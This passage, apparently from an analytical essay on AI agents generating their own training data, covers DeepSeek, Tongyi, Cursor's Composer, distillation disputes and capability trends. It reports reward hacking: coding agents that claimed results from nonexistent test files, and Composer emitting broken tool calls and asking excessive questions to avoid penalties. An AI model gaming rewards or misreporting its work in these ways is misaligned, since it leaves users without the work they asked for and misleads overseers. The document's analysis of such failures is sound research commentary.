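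The general tasks come closest to bootstrapping, because an agent built everything in them, including the verifier. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent first collected information from the internet, put it in a database, and wrote tools for searching it. Then it wrote a simple task, a Python program that solved the task, and a second program that checked the answer. The solution program could get its information only through the tools, so the task had to be possible for any agent with the same tools. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised one of the two programs. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process, adding tools where necessary.

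One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel also determines how much the traveller can spend on meals that day and how good the restaurants must be. Finding a valid plan means searching a huge number of combinations, but a program can check a finished plan immediately.

If the agent misreads its own task in the same way when writing both the solution and the check, the wrong solution will pass. Agreement between the two programs is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof is.

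DeepSeek next ran V3.2 on these tasks and kept only those it solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks but also some of the hardest solvable ones, so the remaining tasks are mostly ones the model could already do occasionally. A task with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of being dropped, and one with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance.

The remaining tasks were still difficult. DeepSeek tested 50 of them on V3.2-Exp, the experimental model that had created them, and it succeeded in only 12% of single attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 62%, so most of the tasks were sound. A model can write problems it usually can't solve because it builds each problem and its solution together, one complication at a time. Absolute Zero relied on a similar asymmetry to write puzzles about Python programs, and V3.2 extends it to tasks that look more like office work.

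The search tasks needed a different check, since no program can confirm an obscure fact. One agent researched a little-known subject and wrote a question and answer about it. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if a verification agent found the first agent's answer correct and all the other answers wrong.

Keeping only the questions that every other agent gets wrong ensures that they are hard, but it also selects for questions whose original answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the original answers are wrong, and that the other agents all fail on 10% of the sound questions. The agents will disagree with nearly every wrong answer, so of 1,000 questions, about 95 sound ones and 50 faulty ones would pass the filter. About a third of the resulting data would then reward a wrong answer. The verification agent has to catch these, and the report doesn't include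 its error rate.

DeepSeek built the software tasks mostly from work people had already done. It collected millions of bug reports and matching fixes from GitHub, and an agent installed the projects and ran their tests. An environment qualified only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before.

### Specialists that train a general model

A developer without a stronger model to learn from can train its own teacher models, as DeepSeek did. It fine-tuned copies of the V3.2 base model to specialise in six fields, three of which were agent work: coding, search and general tool use. It then trained each copy further with large-scale RL. These specialists generated the training data for the final, general model.

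RoboCat also trained a general model on specialists' records, but its specialists learned only by imitation, whereas RL can improve a specialist well beyond its examples. The method is also a looser version of AlphaZero's, with RL in place of search. RL finds better behaviour in one field, and the general model learns to reproduce it.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on the specialists' data scored only marginally below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. This last stage mixed reasoning, agent work and general helpfulness, because training on them one after another risks erasing earlier skills, just as gameplay training erased some of SIMA 2's knowledge of science. The answer to the third of the five questions is therefore favourable for V3.2, because the model that learned from the agents is the general model that the company releases.

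DeepSeek also wanted a model that could reason while using tools, but it had only examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. It combined the instructions for both in one prompt, and the model occasionally did both at once. That was enough to start the process, since RL can make occasional successes more common.

Only one full round is visible. Testing a second would mean training new specialists from the improved model and measuring whether they gained as much as the first ones. DeepSeek reports that performance kept rising as it raised its RL budget to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Those gains came from extra compute, so they can't be used to estimate the gain ratio.

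Earlier models helped make later ones. V3.2-Exp created tasks for V3.2, and Moonshot used its older K1.5, along with in-house specialist models, to write candidate answers for K2's fine-tuning. But K2 also had its own pretraining run and a new design, so we can't tell from its improvement over K1.5 how much K1.5's data helped.

### Tongyi DeepResearch: agent data before post-training

K2 and V3.2 were trained on agent data only after their general pretraining on text. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab introduced agent data earlier in training. Its agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. It started from a general Qwen3 base model with about 30 billion parameters, which is small compared with K2.

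The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes mid-training, an additional stage between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but many of the documents are records of agents planning, reasoning and choosing between actions. The rationale is that without this stage, post-training has to teach the basics of acting while also teaching the model to follow instructions well. Including a small share of ordinary pretraining text protects the model's other abilities.

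Much of this material contains no real observations. For mid-training, Tongyi Lab relied mainly on two cheap kinds of environment: a simulation and what its report calls a "prior world", in which the agent proposes actions based on what it already knows and receives no response. Such records can teach the form of good research, but they lack the outside evidence that other trajectories contain. The facts behind the questions did come from outside sources, namely web pages and earlier agent trajectories.

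After mid-training, the model was trained on trajectories from strong open models, filtered by rejection sampling, and then with RL. The post-training questions chain together obscure clues. One is about a cavalry officer who governed a western American territory and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. The model must trace his unit through several reorganisations and name the regiment it was exchanged for in the 1930s (the 12th Cavalry). Such questions are easy to generate by following links between facts and hiding the names, but few people would ever need to ask one.

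During RL, a program replaced tasks that the model had mastered with harder ones from a large pool, and the average reward kept rising. In one experiment, the researchers selected tasks for a model that could handle 64,000 tokens and gave the same tasks to versions limited to 48,000 and 32,000. The more limited versions levelled off at lower rewards because many solutions didn't fit within their limits. This supports Jiang's claim that which data is informative depends on the model being trained.

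The finished agent scored 43.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts, compared with 30.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 14.1 for K2. It also improved on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On those tests, however, it had a search engine and Python, while the base model it was compared with had neither, so the results don't show that the underlying model became more general. The report also doesn't compare the final agent with one that skipped mid-training.

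Tongyi Lab calls the whole process a "data flywheel", its term for the data loop, in which each trained agent generates better data for the next. The report explains why this should work but gives no results from successive rounds.

Others have since used agent data in mid-training. *QUEST* (2026) trains research agents on entirely synthetic tasks through mid-training, fine-tuning and RL, and describes its largest model as the best overall among recent open ones. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), which despite its name isn't a Kimi model, still used simulated tools because real servers were too unstable and limited the number of requests. It samples each task as a path through a graph that links each tool to the tools it supplies with inputs. This rules out tasks that need nonexistent tools or unavailable information, which are common when a model writes tasks freely.

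### More environments, or more attempts in the same ones?

A developer with a fixed budget can build more environments or run more attempts in those it already has. A formula from survey statistics helps to show the trade-off. Suppose a model learns a general habit, such as when to double-check a result, by averaging over E environments with k attempts in each. If B measures how much the right habit varies between environments, and W how much the evidence varies between attempts in one environment, the average error is

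B/E + W/(E × k).

Running more attempts shrinks only the second term. With B and W both equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

Making ten times as many attempts in the same 100 environments reduces the error by only 1%, while spreading the original 10,000 attempts over ten times as many environments reduces it by 89%. Another tenfold increase in environments removes less error in absolute terms, because little is left. The formula shows how variety can matter a great deal and still have diminishing returns, although training a neural network is not simple averaging, and RL also needs several attempts at a task to tell better ones from worse.

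*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that two projects, AgentGym and AgentBank, combined web browsing, programming, tool use and simulated physical tasks, and that this mixture improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The survey also warns of diminishing returns from only adding more kinds of environment. One study it covers found that no single training method worked well in every environment. Another suggests that an agent may learn more from easy tasks in a rich environment than from complicated tasks in a plain one.

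The most relevant test of transfer comes from V3.2. DeepSeek started with the pre-RL model and trained it with RL on only the synthetic general tasks. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on two tests of MCP tools, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, although none of their environments or tools had appeared in the RL training. V3.2-Exp, whose RL had covered only search and code, did not improve on these tests.

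In V3.2's training data, search and bug-fixing tasks outnumber the general ones by 17 to 1. The few thousand general tasks, spread over many sets of tools, therefore seem able to teach something that a far larger number of tasks in two settings can't. This is good evidence for the assumption that skills transfer, at least from invented tools to real ones.

It doesn't show whether the number of environments or the number of attempts matters more. The general tasks differed from search and coding in kind as well as in variety, and they resembled the tests more closely. The report doesn't include a direct test, which would keep the total number of attempts fixed and compare, say, 200 of the synthetic environments with all 1,827. It also doesn't test whether practice with travel databases helps with a task as different as writing a legal brief.

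Training data can also vary in how the agent is set up. A model trained in only one harness may struggle in another that formats tool calls differently. *Nex-N1* (2025) describes automatically generating over 200 agent set-ups and environments, ranging from a single agent to an organisation with 34 parts, and using seven formats for tool calls. The resulting models worked well in several popular coding harnesses.

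Building environments automatically lowers their quality, though. When the Nex-N1 researchers had an agent inspect large samples of trajectories, it found tools that returned only placeholder text and widespread reward hacking by coding agents, some of which had reported results from test files that didn't exist. The researchers filtered out such trajectories and used the findings to repair the set-ups. Nobody can inspect thousands of generated environments by hand, so their number can grow only as fast as automatic inspection allows.

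### Stronger models as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for these improvements is that the models were trained on the output of better ones. This is partly true of Tongyi DeepResearch by its developers' account, since other open models generated its fine-tuning trajectories. Moonshot and DeepSeek mention only their own models as sources of fine-tuning data, but American competitors have accused both companies of secretly using the competitors' models.

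In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude, which is not available in China. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's alleged targets included tool use and coding. DeepSeek had allegedly used Claude partly to grade answers against rubrics, which would make the stronger model a verifier instead of a teacher.

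If an agent takes 30 exchanges to complete a task, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude would amount to roughly 113,000 trajectories, more than the tens of thousands that Moonshot reports making for K2's tool-use training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to only 5,000 trajectories. Claude could therefore have supplied a large share of Moonshot's agent data, but it is less likely to have done so for DeepSeek.

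However, Anthropic doesn't say that either K2 or V3.2 trained on Claude's output, and it gives no dates for the Moonshot and DeepSeek campaigns, which could have taken place after K2's release. Anthropic based the attribution on network addresses, account data and reports from industry partners, which outsiders can't check. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it competes with all three companies and used the allegations to argue for American controls on chip exports.

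Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that CNN asked the three companies for comment, and that OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier that month. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations. None of the three companies had publicly responded to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

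The dispute resumed in July over a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The American official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

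K2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on the telecom part of τ²-bench (65.8 against 57.0) but lower on the other two parts. These scores can't settle whether K2 was trained by distillation, because a student model can outperform its teacher on some tasks, especially if someone filters the teacher's attempts.

DeepSeek's experiment with synthetic tasks is more useful here. Even if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included text from Claude, in the later RL stage the model learned from its own attempts and from Python programs that checked them. The further improvement on unfamiliar tools therefore can't have come from imitating another model's answers. A stronger model might have helped to design the tasks, but the report names only DeepSeek's own models. Distillation may explain part of these models' initial ability, but RL in the environments probably added improvements that distillation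 doesn't explain.

For the bootstrapping argument, the size of that addition matters more than whether one company broke another's terms of service. A company that is catching up can take new information from the leaders at every round, but the leaders have to get it from environments and people. A gain ratio measured on a follower could therefore easily be too high for a leader.

### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

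An agent may work for an hour and produce 20,000 tokens, after which a verifier returns a single word: pass or fail. In the terms of information theory, that result carries at most one bit, the amount in one toss of a fair coin. It carries less if the outcome was easy to predict. For a success rate of p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits of information because it is so unlikely, while a failure carries about 0.014 bits. Successes are so rare that the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt.

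The RL method that DeepSeek and Tongyi Lab used illustrates this shortage. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores 0.94 and each failure scores −0.06. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing. The last column of the table below shows how often a group of 16 has both successes and failures.

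| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Groups of 16 that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 1.6% |

With 16 attempts per prompt, one pass through V3.2's 85,000 prompts would give at most 1.4 million bits, or about 170 kilobytes. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from predicting each of trillions of tokens.

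Developers respond by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. Moonshot did this for K2, and Tongyi Lab discarded tasks that its model always or never solved. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, however. V3.2-Exp solved 12% of its synthetic tasks on a single attempt and 26% within four attempts. If each task had had the same 12% chance, four attempts would have solved 40% of them. The model must therefore have solved some tasks often and many almost never. The average information was lower than the 0.53 bits that a uniform 12% chance would give.

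RL takes a lot of compute because each attempt yields little information, but that information can still be useful. Learning whether an attempt succeeded bears directly on what the developer wants to improve, while most of what there is to predict in a web page is wording and trivia. One success on a hard task can also reveal a sequence of useful actions.

More detailed feedback would also help. A judge that scored eight criteria separately could supply up to eight bits. But the survey by Huang and colleagues finds that scoring individual steps helps inconsistently and encourages reward hacking, because a model can earn points for trivial patterns.

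*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) instead trains agents without rewards. A trajectory contains many observations besides its final result, but common training methods make little direct use of them. In Tongyi's fine-tuning, for example, the model read what its tools returned but was trained only to produce its own thoughts, actions and summaries. Under early experience, the agent also learns to predict the observations, by trying its own actions at points along expert demonstrations and training on the states that follow.

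Suppose an agent booking travel enters a return date earlier than the departure date, and the site rejects it with an error message. If the model had given that message a probability of one in 1,000, seeing it provides about 10 bits of information. The agent can learn from this even if it never completes a booking, whereas a verifier would have recorded only another failure.

The second part of the method is reflection. The agent examines one of its poor actions and what followed, then explains in writing what was wrong with the action. The explanation becomes training data, from which the agent can learn a lesson that applies to similar situations, although the explanation may be wrong.

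Early experience is a better answer to the objection about bits than to the objection about human help. Many of the extra bits are useless. A page's advertisements, for example, are hard to predict and irrelevant to the booking. Learning what an action causes also doesn't teach the agent whether anyone wants that result. It learns this from the expert demonstrations, so people still supply part of the information. The agent learns how a booking site behaves if its observations come from the real site, but if they come from a simulator like K2's, it learns only to predict another model.

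## Cursor's Composer: a coding agent retrained on its users' sessions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, can learn from real users, whereas the customers in Kimi K2's training were simulated by another model. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, has trained two models on users' reactions: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Composer comes closer than any other case to what the bootstrapping argument describes, agents that do useful work and improve from the record of it.

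### Tab and the value of silence

Tab runs on every user action, handling more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough in its prediction, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how a reward can teach this. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

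0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion. GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, had used a separate small model to screen out suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor changed the model that writes the suggestions.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537. Fewer rejected suggestions make the editor less annoying, but these figures are little evidence that the model had become better at predicting what a programmer wanted to write.

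### The five-hour cycle

Cursor released the first version of Composer on 29 October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Composer*). Cursor trained it mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the simulations have to resemble a user's computer very closely, because the model can sometimes detect a fake one.

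In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a method for training on live sessions. Their main reason for using live sessions is that the user is harder to simulate than the computer. Each round of training has five steps.

1. **Serve.** Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through a setting called Auto.
2. **Collect.** Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of interaction into rewards.
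3. **Update.** Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. **Test.** The new checkpoint runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of performance.
5. **Release.** If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can complete four rounds a day. The post doesn't give the full reward formula, but part of the reward comes from Composer's edits. Cursor also measures whether those edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.

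These signals differ in how well they meet Silver and Sutton's condition that rewards should come from the consequences of an action. A programmer may accept a Tab suggestion before running the code, so acceptance is partly a prediction that the code will work. An edit that remains in the codebase meets the condition better because it has usually had some chance to fail.

### Why the data goes stale

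Both models train on reactions to the current version. The reason lies in the formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the weights to raise the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π_θ(a | s) · R(s, a) ].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. The average, E, has to run over actions that this same model takes. Once an update changes the weights, the old records are of a different model's actions.

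Suppose the old version proposed a certain edit 50% of the time and the new one proposes it 10% of the time. The edit appears five times too often in the old records, so it would have too much influence on the next update. A developer can correct for this by giving each record that contains the edit a weight of 0.2.

The correction becomes unreliable for an agent because the weights for successive actions multiply. If the new version is 10% more likely to take each of the 20 actions in one session, that session gets a weight of 6.7. A 20-action session in which it is 10% less likely to take each action gets a weight of 0.12. The first session counts 55 times as much as the second, so a few sessions can dominate the update. Old records also don't include users' reactions to mistakes that only the new version makes.

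Some methods, including the one that trained AgiBot's fleet of robots, work better than others with older data. Jackson and colleagues expect older data would make Composer harder to train and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They need large batches even with fresh data because user reactions are noisy.

This gives an advantage to products with many users. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, and Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time. If data collection took up most of Composer's five hours, a competitor with 1% of the traffic would need about three weeks to gather a batch of the same size.

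### How much did Composer improve?

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The post doesn't state whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative and 80% of edits had stayed in the codebase before, about 82% would stay now. That improvement is useful in a product that so many people use all day. An A/B test on real users is also a stronger check than a score from the model that supplied the rewards.

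It is weak evidence of greater general ability, though. An agent can please its users more by answering faster, matching their coding style or making smaller changes. It can also raise the share of its edits that last by attempting fewer hard requests. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and 90% of the edits for easy requests last, compared with 40% for hard ones, for an overall rate of 80%. If the agent stops attempting half the hard requests, the rate rises to 84%, but users get 76 lasting edits instead of 80. Cursor reports no tests of whether training on coding sessions helped or harmed Composer at other kinds of work.

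The post also doesn't report gains by round, so readers can't calculate a gain ratio from it. The gain from a single round would be hard to measure anyway. With a starting rate of 80%, detecting a relative improvement of 2.28% takes roughly 3,800 edits in each group, if the difference has to be twice its standard error. If 30 checkpoints had contributed equally to that improvement, detecting one checkpoint's share would take about 3.5 million edits in each group. Jackson and colleagues plot the training score over successive checkpoints, but the loop optimises that score, and a model can raise it without becoming more useful.

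### Two ways Composer avoided a penalty

A typical example of reward hacking in programming is splitting code into needlessly small functions to score better on a measure of complexity. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer reduced its penalties by changing its behaviour without improving it.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This can happen without any planning by the model, because each ordinary failure made the actions that led to it less likely, while broken calls were never penalized and so became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

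In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions. Some of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward didn't discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

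In both failures, the agent exploits the zero reward for doing nothing, the same feature that makes Tab's reward work. When a programmer would probably reject a suggestion, Tab scores better by showing nothing, which is also what the programmer wants while typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed. If doing nothing earns zero and a difficult attempt earns a negative reward on average, training will steer the agent away from difficult work.

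Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the incentive for reward hacking but makes it easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The researchers compare each attempted hack to a bug report that helps them improve the system.

That argument holds best for failures that users notice quickly. Most users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. An edit with a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months will look successful until then, and a user who gives up on the product may never send a dissatisfied reply. The comparison with a bug report also implies that somebody reads the report and writes the fix. Cursor's engineers did that work between rounds, so any improvement that followed didn't come from the loop alone.

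Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours before users return to judge the finished result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will be hard to combine with five-hour rounds, because a checkpoint may be out of date before users have judged much of its work.

### Which model got the benefit?

Cursor built Composer 2, the version it released in March 2026, on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining its own foundation model. The company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi in the software, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the final one. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for further training as Moonshot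 had used to train the base.

That extra compute covered much more than live sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by RL, and attributes the specialised model's strength to training that closely matched its intended work. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Its successor, Composer 2.5, averaged 6.7 minutes per task on an independent coding index, compared with 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium setting, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Neither result shows how much real-time RL contributed, and the A/B test covered the earlier Composer 1.5, whose base model Cursor hasn't confirmed in the same way.

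Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial arrangement that Moonshot described as authorised. There is no public evidence that Cursor sent its user data to Moonshot, and it didn't need to, since anyone with a copy of open weights can train that copy independently. If Moonshot received none of the data, the users' sessions improved Cursor's specialist model but not the general Kimi model, much as SIMA 2's experience left Gemini unchanged.

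SpaceX could close this gap. It had already merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and in June 2026 it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes a SpaceX statement that it and Cursor had been jointly training a model for several months. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that they released Grok 4.5 together in July. Joint training doesn't prove that users' sessions went into Grok, but the company that collects the sessions now also trains a general foundation model, so the full loop is possible within one company.

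### Who may train on a coding session?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have foundation models and coding agents, so their main remaining obstacle is getting permission to train on users' sessions. Under their terms in late 2025, whether they had permission depended mostly on the type of account.

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could train on sessions, including those in Claude Code, if the user's setting allowed it | No training by default |
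| OpenAI | Could train on sessions unless the user opted out | No training by default |
| Google | Could use sessions in the individual version of Gemini Code Assist unless the user opted out | No training on Standard or Enterprise sessions |

Companies revise these terms often, so the details may have changed. The division matters for the data loop because large firms' private codebases contain many of the long, complicated tasks that are still hard for agents. Training data drawn mostly from personal accounts will include fewer of these tasks.

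The developers also restrict how other companies may use their models' outputs. A coding tool that offers several companies' models can collect each model's answers and users' reactions to them. If the tool's maker also trains its own model, this data would be excellent for distillation, because users have already marked which answers were good.

That concern contributed to a public dispute after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing a contract that Twitter had broken under Musk and his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI was not a neutral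 party, since it had spent much of the year in court against Musk.

The cutoff would have affected only a small part of Cursor's business. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. That share can still be a lot of training data, since 5% of every trillion tokens of traffic would be 50 billion tokens.

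OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November it announced a temporary extension, and on 30 November Cursor became Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Two days later the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it brings the entire GPT-6 family to the tool, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

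### What users add and what the agent adds

A session that trains Composer combines work from several sources.

| Part of the session | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| The request and the existing code | The user, often with colleagues |
| The choice of files, commands and edits | The agent |
| Error messages and test results | The user's software |
| Acceptance, corrections and complaints | The user |
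| The reward formula, monitoring and release tests | Cursor's staff |

The agent supplies most of the actions and may find some solutions the user wouldn't have thought of. People supply nearly all the tasks and most of the judgement. Some of their corrections carry far more information than a pass or fail. For example, a user who replies that the dates should put the day first has explained both what was wrong and how to fix it.

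Users give this help with little extra effort, since they would do most of it anyway to get their work done. But for the bootstrapping argument, the sessions are partly a new supply of human data. Jackson and colleagues mention that the volume of use has grown 10- to 100-fold, so human input is also rising quickly. A fair measurement of the gain ratio would have to hold constant the number of users and the time they spend.

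If users kept bringing the same tasks, a better agent would learn less from each one. By the formula for the information in a pass or a fail, a verdict carries 0.72 bits on average when users accept 80% of the agent's work and 0.29 bits when they accept 95%. Users can prevent this decline by giving the agent harder work as it improves. A programmer who once asked for a single function may later ask for a whole feature, without anyone at Cursor having to design the harder task. R-Zero tried to generate harder questions with a Challenger model, but the answers became less reliable as the difficulty rose.

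Harder tasks could also make users' judgement less reliable. A programmer can check ten lines of code in a minute, but few will read ten thousand lines before accepting them. If users accept large changes without reading them, their acceptance will reflect their trust in the agent more than the quality of its code.

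## Frontier models from 2024 to 2026: is progress compounding?

If the data loop compounds, the strongest models should improve faster each year with the same computing power and human effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both foundation models and agents in heavy use, so the effect should appear in their models first.

Progress in these models could also speed up because agents now write code and run experiments for AI researchers, which can lead to better algorithms even if no agent's trajectory enters the training data. The bootstrapping argument depends on agents generating training data, but the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish are mostly about agents helping with research.

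### Fourteen points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that Epoch AI can compare models released years apart, even after the best models have reached the top of individual tests. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. Such a curve has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

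where C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Each extra point of C multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If a is 0.2, for example, a rise of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 16, which takes a model from 10% to 65%. A straight line on the index therefore means rapid progress on any particular test.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch's scores for three record-setting models show this steady rise.

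| Period | Models | Rise | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The data are too imprecise to establish such a close match. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the pace in the second period could have been from about 11 to 19 points a year. A moderate acceleration or slowdown would be hard to detect. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is well within that range.

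Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose once, from about 8 points a year to about 15, around April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL, although the estimated change came five months before the first reasoning model. Since reasoning models learn by RL from their own checked attempts, this is the best sign so far of the data loop at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents its framework as a way to detect the rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause. But the method looks for a single turning point, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

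A compounding loop with a gain ratio above 1 would also keep raising the rate of progress, rather than changing it once as a new training method can. Epoch's comparison with models without reasoning, which improved by only 6 points a year, doesn't settle the matter either. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and the record-setting models without reasoning end with GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

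The newest models haven't changed the evidence much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, at the top of the index. Epoch also tested these two and four other models on some of its own real work, and none met its standard for employees.

An average over many tests can hide a large jump on one of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The article describes the model as improving even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, a general language model got better at something quite unlike its usual work, which is a kind of transfer that SIMA 2 didn't show. The scores don't show which training caused the improvement.

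### Why a straight line settles so little

Developers' computing power has also grown rapidly over the same period. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling every year and Anthropic's quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. This money also pays for serving customers, so training compute may have grown at a different rate.

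Because inputs are growing this fast, very different data loops can produce the same trend on the index. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, dividing a steady gain of 14 points a year into a part from extra compute and human effort and a part from the data loop.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
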